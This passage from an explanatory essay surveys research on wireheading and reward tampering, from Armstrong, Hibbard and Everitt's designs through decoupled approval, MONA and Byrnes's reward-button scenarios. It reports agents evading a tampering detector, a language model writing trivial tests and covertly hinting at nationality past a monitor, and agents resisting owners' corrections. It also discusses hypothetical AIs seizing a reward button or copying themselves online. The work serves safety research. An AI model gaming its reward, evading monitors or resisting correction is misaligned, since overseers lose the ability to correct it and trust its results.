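Stuart Armstrong, whose definition of wireheading appeared earlier, divides the agent into five parts: one interprets the evidence, one generates plans, one predicts their results, one scores those results by the utility function, and one picks the plan to carry out. He asks what would happen if one part became far more capable than the others.

A part of the agent could break down when it gets more computing power. For example, a predictor with a rough model of a human might search so many possibilities that it began to detect humans everywhere and predict that rocks and waterfalls would answer questions. In most cases this would only make the agent useless. A breakdown in the scoring part would be more dangerous, because the agent might pursue nearly random goals very competently.

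Armstrong is more worried about one part of the agent becoming very good at its own narrow job. Suppose the job of the part that picks plans is to get high scores from the scoring part. If it became capable enough, it might pick plans that would make the scoring part give falsely high scores in future, or that would rewire it. It would then protect the scoring part to keep the scores high. The agent as a whole would wirehead even though its utility function was about the real world.

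One reader asked why anyone would train the picker to raise future scores instead of choosing the best plan now. The reader could not see how this problem would arise, even if finding a good plan required a difficult search. The reader also doubted that the other parts would seek resources for themselves, since any plan to do so would still have to go through the scoring part.

Whether Armstrong's worry applies depends on how the designer builds the picker. If the picker is a single line of code that returns the plan with the highest score, the worry doesn't apply, because the code isn't optimising for later scores. If it is a neural network trained over many steps to collect as much score as possible, the score is its reward signal and the scoring part is its reward function. The designer has then put a reinforcement learner inside a utility-based agent, and all the arguments about reward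 maximisers apply to it.

### Tying the goal to the thing it means

Even when its parts are well-behaved, a model-based utility function is only as reliable as the model. Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than by wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

This is true, but a robot's errors about everyday objects are easier to find than its errors about changes to its own code. A robot that confuses everyday objects will soon cause trouble, and its owner will notice. A robot could be right about floors, pistols and hair dryers and still be wrong about what a change to its code would do, because it has had few chances to test those predictions.

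The utility function also has to refer to something in the model. In chess, the designer can write down the whole game in advance and define a win precisely, but a robot in the physical world learns its model as it goes, so the things its utility function should refer to are not yet in the model when the designer writes the function. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that the designer write a description, which the agent later matches to something it has learned. To value John Smith's health, for example, the agent would need a description of him, perhaps with his address and photographs, and a way of recognising health. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. In the lamp example, matching is trivial because the model contains only one variable that the agent observes.

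A bad match between a machine's symbols and the world could be worse than no match. Tyler imagines telling a superintelligent machine to cool the planet and giving it a set of thermometers. If it takes the goal to be low readings, it can put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Omohundro correctly advises defining utility by what you want to happen in the world, but somebody still has to make the machine's symbol for temperature stand for the planet's temperature. As with Cohen's magic box and camera, experience with working thermometers may not settle whether the symbol stands for the temperature or the readings.

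The utility function may also stop fitting the agent's picture of the world later, if the agent learns something that changes that picture at a basic level. Yampolskiy calls this an ontological crisis. He adds that a clever agent might revise its picture on purpose to disable part of its goal. A realistic agent would have no motive to do this if it could foresee the effect, but it could still make its utility function stop fitting by accident while learning something true.

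A person could inspect a small model to check that the utility function refers to the right variable. But Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects future systems to learn models more complex than any human mental model. He imagines a company whose AI serves billions of customers and learns in detail how they influence one another. The company's chief executive can't understand what the AI has learned, gives up trying, and tells it to maximise profits.

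## Reward learners redesigned to remove the incentive

An agent with an explicit utility function needs somebody to write that function, and nobody knows how to write one for a goal like "keep the house pleasant". A reward learner only needs feedback, such as an owner pressing a button when the house looks good. Several researchers have therefore tried to keep the feedback but change how the agent uses it, so that tampering no longer benefits the agent.

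### Scoring plans by the current rule

Suppose the cleaning robot plans ten steps ahead, without discounting, and its reward function gives 1 for each step on which the dirt sensor reads zero. Vacuuming takes three steps and the floor then stays clean, so this plan earns 7. The robot could instead spend the first step rewriting its reward function to give 1 whatever the sensor reads, and then do nothing. This plan earns 9, so an ordinary reward maximiser would rewrite its reward function.

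The 9 depends on the robot scoring the future by the new rule. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse a design that scores every future step by the rule the agent has now. Write R(s; θ) for the reward that rule θ gives in state s. When planning at step k,

- an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ), using whichever rule is in force at each later step t
- the redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ), using today's rule throughout.

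This is called current-reward-function optimisation. If the robot rewrites its rule and stops cleaning, the sensor keeps detecting dirt, and today's rule gives 0 for all ten steps. Cleaning scores 7, so it is now the better choice. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber, who ran into the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could change any part of their own code.

The 0 depends on the robot foreseeing that it will stop cleaning, like the realistic agents in the self-modification theorem. A designer can also build a robot that plans as if it will always act on its present rule, like the ignorant agents. The difference matters when the owner wants to change the rule. Suppose a baby is asleep, and the owner sends an update that gives 0.5 for each silent step and nothing for clean floors.

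| Plan | Ordinary reward maximiser | Current rule, foresees its changed behaviour | Current rule, ignores its changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule and vacuum | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rewrite the rule to always give 1 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Accept the owner's update | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The robot in the last column would waste a step by rewriting the rule and gain nothing. It rates accepting the update exactly as highly as refusing it, so it has no reason to block it. Once the update arrives, the robot plans by the new rule and goes quiet. The robot in the middle column refuses the update, just as a realistic agent resists correction.

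The same thing happens in the grid with rocks and diamonds. An agent that foresees how the user's correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while one that ignores this change accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

A robot with no incentive to prevent changes to its rule also won't protect that rule from a software bug or a stranger. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its rule or for the user to be able to change it. They suggest that Q-learning, which estimates values as if the agent will always take the best action later, may naturally ignore changes to the rule. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

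Both versions assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the rule, because the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The version that foresees its changed behaviour also assumes that the rule carries no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the rule to see how the user reacts.

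The version that ignores changes can't prepare for an update it expects. Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent that instead works out what rule the user would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and waiting. Its real actions don't affect what that rule would have been, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. But it may ignore a real update that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. It also has a reason to seek information about that case, possibly by unwelcome means. A related design, which learns the user's intended rule directly, might interrogate the user by force.

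### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

Scoring by the current rule doesn't help if there is a roll of tape on the floor. Taping over the lens takes one step and gives nine zero readings, which are worth 9 under the current rule too. To prevent input tampering, the designer has to change the rule's input.

The rule could use the whole history of the robot's actions and observations, and withhold reward if the robot has ever gone near the tape. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable rule of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the rule can be designed to give reward only while the agent follows that policy. They admit this would seldom be useful, since programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

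A more practical option, from Hibbard, is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world as input. A robot that has taped over its lens still believes the dust is there.

A machine stores its beliefs as numbers, and the meaning of those numbers can change. Suppose the robot's world model represents "90% sure the floor is clean" as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would now reward the robot for believing the floor is dirty. A robot that foresees this has a reason to stop its world model from learning. As before, the designer can remove this reason by making the robot plan as if its current world model will stay in use.

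Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent combining this with current-reward-function optimisation has nothing to gain from either kind of tampering, if their assumptions hold. The hardest assumption to meet is that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If the world model is a large neural network, its designer may not know which numbers represent dust, and the agent could earn reward by forming beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

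The beliefs also have to include what the owner cares about. A world model trained to predict observations only has to track what affects those observations. If nothing the robot will see depends on the dust under the sofa, training doesn't push its model to represent that dust, and a belief-based reward can't make the robot clean there.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

An agent also gains less from forging its reward if it treats reward as information. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that assumes there is an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise it. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate function and updates these probabilities using the rewards it receives.

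The paper proves that this alone changes nothing, because such an agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does. The agent can still manipulate its evidence to favour an easier goal. In the paper's example, a chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the hypothesis that losing is good, so the agent expects to become certain of that hypothesis and values the plan at 1.

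To prevent this, the paper has the agent compare two predictions of the reward in each state s:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r, including the effects of any tampering.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility is r, according to the agent's present beliefs about the utility function.

The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. If the chess agent loses and fixes its sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3, so this action is forbidden. Among the permitted actions, the value of an action a simplifies to

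V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and candidate utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so forging it gains nothing. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from rewards, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge, where seeing the milk should convince you that it is there but deciding to look should not.

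This design covers interference anywhere between the evaluator's judgement and the number the agent receives. A toy model used to test it had 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose the condition in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint restricted the redesigned agent to states in which the sensor reported accurately.

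The theory covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and the paper leaves longer sequences to later work. The two predictions must also agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which is not guaranteed. The paper suggests calibrating them in a few states where the designer is sure of the sensor. Two such states were enough in the toy model, which had ten candidate utility functions, but a household robot would need far more candidates. The check can also miss a sensor stuck at 0 in states where every candidate assigns a utility of 0. The paper argues that an agent with nothing to gain from breaking its sensor is unlikely to do so by accident.

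### How much a corrupted signal can teach

A year later, Everitt and colleagues (2017) asked how well any agent can do if some of its rewards are false. They measured failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows the truth from the start.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with a true reward of 0.9 has a true reward of 0.1 instead. The corruption also differs, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves identically. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step, so it must do badly in one world if it does well in the other.

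Even in a much easier version of the problem, where the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, many states have high true reward, and only a few are corrupt, an ordinary reward maximiser can lose almost all the true reward it could have earned. So can an agent that treats observed reward as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. If ten states might be corrupt and two of them are, either agent can end up losing 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

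The evidence-based agent fails because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt. This is a serious concern for value reinforcement learning, which also uses reward as evidence. That method's constraint helps only if the agent's two predictions are reliable, which requires the designer to know some states where the sensor is accurate.

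Giving the agent more sources of information about reward helps a great deal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, after the water has short-circuited its sensor. With other sources, it could learn about the shower while in the kitchen, by watching what people do, reading stories about what they value, or getting an occasional careful evaluation from a person.

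Let q be the largest number of states that can be corrupt. The paper proves that an agent can learn the entire true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe the reward of each state from

- at least one state known to be safe, or
- more than 2q different states.

If at most one room can corrupt the robot's information, three rooms are enough, because at least two will give the correct answer and the robot can go with the majority.

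Majority voting works only if the corruption depends on where the robot is. If its owner is wrong about showers, the robot will get the same wrong opinion in every room. The robot might also corrupt its source of information. The paper describes an agent that learns from stories and finds a state in which it hears only stories about its own greatness. Majority voting can correct for one such state, but not for an agent that can corrupt the source everywhere.

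### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried a version of this separation on neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They trained agents on approval, meaning a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise its next rating, with a discount rate of 0.

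An agent trained this way can still gain by tampering if tampering takes only one action. Suppose a robot deserves a rating of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for pressing a certain button, but pressing the button adds 10 to the rating it receives. The robot receives 1 for vacuuming and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

In decoupled approval, the robot draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. If the robot presses the button half the time, then on average the extra 10 is added to half the answers about vacuuming and half the answers about the button. The average rating is therefore 1 + 5 = 6 for vacuuming and 0 + 5 = 5 for the button. Vacuuming stays ahead by 1, as it would without tampering.

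Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, and the agent could change that distance by pushing or throwing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true value by more than 10. They trained agents with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

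| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

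Most of the improvement came from making the agents short-sighted. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across one while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and decoupled agents trained with policy gradients tampered only as often as an agent that had no reason to.

The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

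These results come from only a few training runs per method. The supervisor was also unrealistically good, because the researchers built it from a network already trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing anyone carry them out.

The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions by the same amount. This assumption fails if an action can improve its own rating more than the others. For example, a robot might flatter its owner until the owner approves of flattery. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method would still work if such actions were rare enough during training.

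### Looking only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on short-sightedness without decoupling. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later:

score = immediate reward + approval

Rewards from later steps don't count towards the score. If the robot fetches tape now to cover its lens later, training doesn't reinforce the fetching unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The method can therefore discourage both input tampering and reward-function tampering, as long as the tampering takes more than one step.

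The sensor test uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, up to a limit of 50 steps. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, so an agent that leaves the camera unblocked delivers one box and earns slightly less than 1. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, which earns 2 minus step penalties of at most 0.5. The designers' intended reward gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, for a total of 0.

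Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent delivered a single box as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. The same difference appeared between neural networks trained with MONA and those trained ordinarily. When a network started out always blocking the camera, MONA training made it stop.

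The overseer in this test had a large advantage, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and a longer horizon made blocking the camera more likely. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. In practice, designers won't know how many steps the shortest route to tampering takes.

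The researchers also used MONA to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. An automatic judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Under MONA, the reward for the code didn't affect how the model learned to write tests, and the model wrote code that sorted the list. The MONA-trained model earned less reward in training than the ordinarily trained model but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The set-up was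 somewhat artificial because the prompts told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the deliberately biased data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher by learning to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and nationality didn't affect its decisions.

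The hinting came back when the researchers based approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The model in training learned to write summaries that steered the copy's decisions. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

MONA can't prevent tampering that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that looked up the expected answers to its tests. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now. A designer can divide the task into smaller steps, but the agent must be unable to do serious harm in any one of them.

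MONA may also make agents less capable, because they learn only long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since they thought the risks were still limited and better monitoring should come first.

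They also warn that MONA stops training from rewarding tampering only when the tampering takes several steps. A model that has developed a character of its own may still tamper, even if its training never encouraged it to.

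## Agents whose goals emerge from learning

A trained system can end up with goals that nobody wrote down, because the goals arise from many learned parts acting together. Such a system might be easier to corrupt with artificial reward than one that plans using an explicit utility function.

Writers on AI have mostly made this claim in passing. Herd and colleagues report a general belief that a reinforcement learner would hack its own motivation and that an agent maximising a fixed goal would not. Tyler thinks that a neural network trained by positive and negative feedback is especially likely to be vulnerable, and adds that this is the only architecture for which there is practical proof that it works. Neither sets out a full argument from the lack of a written goal. The version below is a reconstruction:

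1. An emergence-based system stores what it values in learned associations, and reward rewrites those associations.
2. The system has no separate goal by which a plan to tamper would score badly.
3. An artificial reward therefore attracts the system, and receiving it changes the system so that the attraction grows.
4. An agent with a utility function over the state of the world rejects the same plan, and no reward can rewrite that function.

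### Three meanings of "exposed"

Saying that one design is more exposed than another could mean any of three things:

- It has an incentive to tamper, because tampering beats honest work by its own way of scoring plans.
- Contact changes it, so that it tampers more readily after receiving artificial reward.
- It has access, because some action open to it reaches the reward channel.

An agent can have an incentive to wirehead, the access to do it, or a susceptibility to being changed by it, without having all three. A planner that maximises reward has the incentive but not the access if it works in a sealed room with its reward wire set in concrete. Someone who would never choose to try heroin, but would become addicted if another person injected them, has no overall incentive but would still be changed by the drug. A utility-based robot with full control of its own memory has access, but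 may not be exposed in any other way.

None of the four steps covers access, which depends on how people build and install a system. Tomasik notes that people can't change their beliefs at will, because no nerves run from the brain's control centres to the connections that store beliefs. An animal fleeing a predator can't make itself believe that it is relaxing on a beach. A machine that could edit its own parameters would lack this protection, whether or not anyone had specified its goal.

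### What reward rewrites

Reward changes what learning systems value. According to Herd and colleagues, anything that predicts a reward can become rewarding in itself to people. This is how people learn to pursue money, and how some come to spend their time collecting stamps even when their neighbours are hungry. Herd and colleagues call this motivation drift, and it doesn't require tampering with the reward signal.

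*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes such a system as a planner with a little demon in its head. The planner acts on its desires, and the demon, which stands for the learning algorithm, edits them to match the rewards that arrive. If the planner gives a situation 10 points of desire and the situation brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the 10. The demon understands nothing about the world, so it may credit or blame whatever the planner was thinking about at the time.

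Byrnes gives two reasons why the demon may not make the planner value reward above everything else, even though nothing predicts reward as well as reward itself. The first is that if credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives slightly too late to receive it.

He calls the second "Finders Keepers". A child learns early that eating candy brings pleasure. Years later she learns that the pleasure comes from signals in her brain. But the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so the bracketed error term in the temporal-difference update is zero and the thought of brain signals gets no credit. This is the blocking effect that appeared in the experiments on cocaine.

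Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody the strong one, because learning has also assigned credit to food, friendship and many other things. He expects this learning process to work similarly in a machine, but leaves open whether a wireheading drive would appear and how strong it would be.

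A weak drive is only safe if the other motives outweigh it. Tomasik writes a parent's utility as a weighted sum, with the parent's own happiness at full weight and each child's at half. Suppose a pleasure machine would raise the parent's happiness from 6 to 10 but lower that of each of two children from 7 to 2. The parent's utility would rise by 4 but fall by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for each child, or 5 in total, so the parent refuses. If the machine could raise the parent's happiness to 12, the gain would be 6 and the parent would accept. Human pleasure presumably has an upper limit. A reward signal may not have one unless the designer sets it, so a motive that is weak at ordinary levels of reward might still outweigh the others at higher levels.

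### Eurisko's ratings

Eurisko is a real case of learned values going wrong: a rule in this discovery program earned a very high rating by taking credit for other rules. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program rated the worth of every concept between 0 and 1,000 and changed these ratings with experience.

One concept was the energy gun, a weapon in a war game about fleets of spaceships. It had two ratings, both starting at 500. One measured how useful the guns were on a ship. It fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles, because a ship could carry enough armour to make the guns harmless. The other measured how useful the concept was to Eurisko's own research. It fell to 400 after the program spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little.

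Learning of this kind could be very effective. Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. After the organisers changed the rules, a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

Eurisko's rules were also concepts with worth ratings, and a rule could examine and modify other rules just as it could modify a type of ship. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. He also stored the program's control procedure as a concept so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

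Eurisko stored its values where its own activity could change them, much as the first premise describes. The rule that took credit for others' work required no foresight, because the rating system rewarded it once it existed.

But Eurisko is weaker evidence about emergent goals. Its values were stored as numbers that anyone could look up, such as the one for energy guns, rather than spread through a neural network. It went wrong largely because its rules could tamper with how they were scored, and Lenat's remedy of putting the scoring code out of reach fixed only that. A program with a carefully written utility function could fail the same way if its rules could edit the records that function depended on.

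### Can a learned system object?

The second premise is that a system without a written goal has no basis for rejecting a plan to tamper with its reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) gives the best-known reason to doubt this. A reader quotes it at length in the comments on another essay by Byrnes, *Reward button alignment*.

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. At those moments the AI's network is processing the trash, the can and the AI's movements. The reward strengthens whatever computations were active, such as a rule for grabbing any trash in the centre of view. The AI wasn't thinking about reward, so the button press doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward.

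Later the AI learns what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would reinforce the decision to press it, so that it would press more and more and stop putting trash away. Its choices still come from rules about trash, and by those rules this is a bad outcome. Turner concludes that a sufficiently reflective AI probably wouldn't seek the button.

If this is right, a collection of learned tendencies can guide an agent's behavior as a written goal would. Turner's AI behaves like the realistic agent that refuses the pill, although none of its components specifies a goal.

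However, the argument assumes a sophisticated AI. The reader who quotes Turner objected later that an agent would need a model of its own values and how they might change, and a preference for keeping them. The reader thought a standard model-based agent would probably have neither and would just maximise reward. Byrnes replied that a full artificial general intelligence would almost certainly have both. They may be talking about different machines. A present-day cleaning robot could easily lack any model of its own values, and Turner's reasoning would then give no grounds to expect it to avoid wireheading.

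Herd and colleagues raise a subtler problem, using a thought experiment related to the experience machine. Somebody offers you an implant that would make every moment delightful, without the usual drawbacks of drugs. As with the pill, whether you accept depends on whether you judge the offer by your current goals or by total future reward.

People can find this offer tempting without ever having had an implant. Herd and colleagues suggest that this is because we have enjoyed new pleasures before, so the idea of a new, easy source of pleasure has become attractive in itself. A learned system could acquire the same general attraction from ordinary rewards. It would then have some incentive to tamper with its reward signal before it had ever experienced an artificial reward, even if it judged every plan by its present values.

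A participant in the online discussion *AGI and Wireheading* describes the same mechanism but thinks the attraction is fairly weak. In this account, the part of the brain that learns from reward memorises which thoughts have led to reward. In somebody who has never wireheaded, the thought "I am going to wirehead now" has never done so. The thought "I am going to feel really good" has, but it encourages wireheading only indirectly, and concern about neglecting one's family can outweigh it.

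None of this settles how current trained models behave. Experiments that let models influence their own grades, such as those in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, are better evidence than intuitions about implants.

### The same robot, early and late

The timing of an agent's first encounter with an artificial reward can matter as much as the agent's design. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions each morning. It can tidy the room, after which its owner presses a button once and it receives a reward of 1, or it can lean on the button itself and receive 5. The robot keeps a value for each action, starting at 0, and after each try it moves that action's value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It normally takes the action with the higher value, and chooses at random if the values are equal.

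If the button is within reach from the start, the robot soon tries it. One press raises the button's value to 0.5, while one morning of tidying raises the value of tidying only to 0.1. Even if the robot tidies first, it will find the button as soon as it explores. From then on it prefers the button, whose value reaches about 3.3 after ten presses. The robot never learned to tidy, so the button did not corrupt an existing goal.

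Now suppose the owner locks the button away for the first 100 mornings. By then the value of tidying is almost exactly 1. The owner unlocks the button, and the robot carries on tidying, because the value of pressing is still 0. Then it starts bumping into the button by accident:

| Accidental presses | Value of tidying | Value of pressing | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Tidying |
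| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Tidying |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Tidying |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.36 | Pressing |

Three accidental button presses undo 100 mornings of training. If the robot moved its values three tenths of the way each time, one press would be enough. If it presses the button at random on one morning in a hundred, the third press will come after about 300 mornings on average. For a robot that can't look ahead, introducing the button late delays wireheading but doesn't prevent it.

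Whether a robot that plans will press the button depends on how it scores its plans. If it scores them by expected reward, it will press the button as soon as it understands what the button does, since 5 is more than 1. If it scores them by what training has taught it to value, say a tidy room, pressing scores nothing. It may also foresee what three presses would do to it and avoid the button. Because the button was introduced late, the robot had time to acquire values that count against pressing it.

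*AGI and Wireheading* reaches a similar view by thinking about people. People with families would be horrified at the thought of neglecting them for wireheading, while people addicted to wireheading might be just as horrified at giving it up to have a family. Either attitude can seem stable to the person who holds it, and which one a person holds depends on which came first. A "baby" machine with easy access to its reward channel would therefore try wireheading at once and do little else from then on. As to whether a machine that has grown into a self-aware "adult" would do the same, the answer given is "maybe, maybe not".

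Someone else in the discussion thought that even an adult machine would very likely addict itself. The participant replied that if they had a device for editing their own brain, they would try to become kinder, or might be too scared to use it. This is some evidence of what one reflective adult would do, though people who say this have never had such a device.

Turner's advice, as the reader quotes it, is to keep the button away from the AI until the AI can model the effects of pressing it. It is hard to know when that point has come. An agent might understand what the button does long before it firmly values tidying, and predicting a change in its values helps only if its current values give it a reason to avoid the change.

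### A few doses are enough

The third premise combines a claim about incentive with a claim about contact. Byrnes's writing gives much more support to the claim about contact. In *Reward button alignment* he describes how developers could deliberately make a brain-like AI want them to press a reward button, so that it would do what they asked in exchange. He calls this a terrible plan, since a capable enough AI would want to seize the button and might wipe out humanity to protect it. But he expects the first stage to work, if the developers do several things:

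- They let the AI learn a good deal about the world first.
- They press the button a few times, because telling the AI about it isn't enough.
- They let the AI see each press, perhaps by video, so that a visible event comes just before the reward.
- They keep other sources of reward, such as curiosity, too small to compete.
- They build up a record of pressing when they said they would.

The agent needs a few actual doses, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them and not by hearing about them. Byrnes doesn't think it would need many. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to become good at Go, but a person who has eaten one delicious restaurant meal can already plan a return visit, book a table and work out which bus to take during roadworks. An agent that already plans well can use all its planning ability to pursue a new desire almost immediately. This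 route to wireheading is quicker and more ordinary than the one in Redish's model of addiction, in which a drug's value grows without limit.

However, one reader pointed out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. An AI might likewise come to see its desire for the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove that desire. Byrnes replied that people feel this way because they have many innate drives that compete with the drug, and that his plan turns off the AI's other drives first. Both points suggest that an agent with many motives has some protection against wireheading even after it first experiences the reward, and that an agent trained on a single reward has much less.

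### From the button to the wire

Byrnes doesn't count wanting someone to press a reward button as a wireheading motive. A hungry person wants food, not the reward that eating leads to. In the same way, an AI could want the button pressed without wanting the reward signal to be high. If it took over the button by force, that would be input tampering by most definitions, but the AI would still want the button press, which is an event in the world.

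A natural objection is that this situation is fragile. A very simple agent might be satisfied by a video of the button going down. A somewhat more intelligent agent would need the real button to be pressed. An even more intelligent one would notice that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit, and might try to control the wire instead. On this view, more intelligence would always lead the agent towards the reward signal, so developers would have to stop its understanding at exactly the right level.

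Learning plausibly explains the first part of this sequence. Byrnes describes an AI that starts to want other red buttons pressed as well. If it keeps learning while it works, it will soon lose interest in them, because no reward follows when somebody presses them.

The step from the button to the wire is different, because shorting the wire does bring reward. But the AI can find that out only by doing it or by reasoning about it in advance. If it reasons in advance, it judges the plan by its current desires, which are about the button. It could understand the circuit perfectly and still see no more reason to cut into the wall than Turner's AI has to press its own button. Understanding the circuit better changes what the agent predicts, but its desires change when it receives reward, so shorting the wire by accident would be far more dangerous than studying a diagram of it.

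This answer is persuasive, but it assumes that "the button being pressed" has a definite meaning for the AI. Byrnes himself isn't sure what an AI would do once it gained power. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they enjoyed pressing it, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons and connect them to itself. Training didn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it only included a person pressing one button. A cleverer agent can think of more such cases, so its greater understanding could lead it away from the original task even if it never comes to care about reward itself.

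Hiding the button might seem to help, since the AI would have no visible button to become attached to. Byrnes considers a version in which the AI sends an email, the developers pause it, read the email and choose a score, and the reward arrives the moment the AI resumes. To the AI, sending a good email feels satisfying, the way swallowing food does to a hungry person.

Byrnes still expects trouble because people make mistakes when they give scores. The AI would learn to value seeming to do the task over doing it, and to avoid getting caught rather than avoid misbehaving. The reader who quoted Turner compared this to students punished for cheating, who may come to believe that cheating is wrong or may just wait until the teacher leaves the room. Byrnes fears that the AI would try to copy itself onto the internet to gain power, which would be a serious problem even though it isn't wireheading.

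### Safety in numbers

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the cognitive scientist Loosemore comes close to arguing the opposite of the emergence claim. He asks how an AI could be too clever for anyone to stop and still treat smiley faces as proof that people are happy. Herd and colleagues answer that a goal in hand-written code is separate from the system's intelligence, so the system may be unable to apply its knowledge to interpret the goal sensibly.

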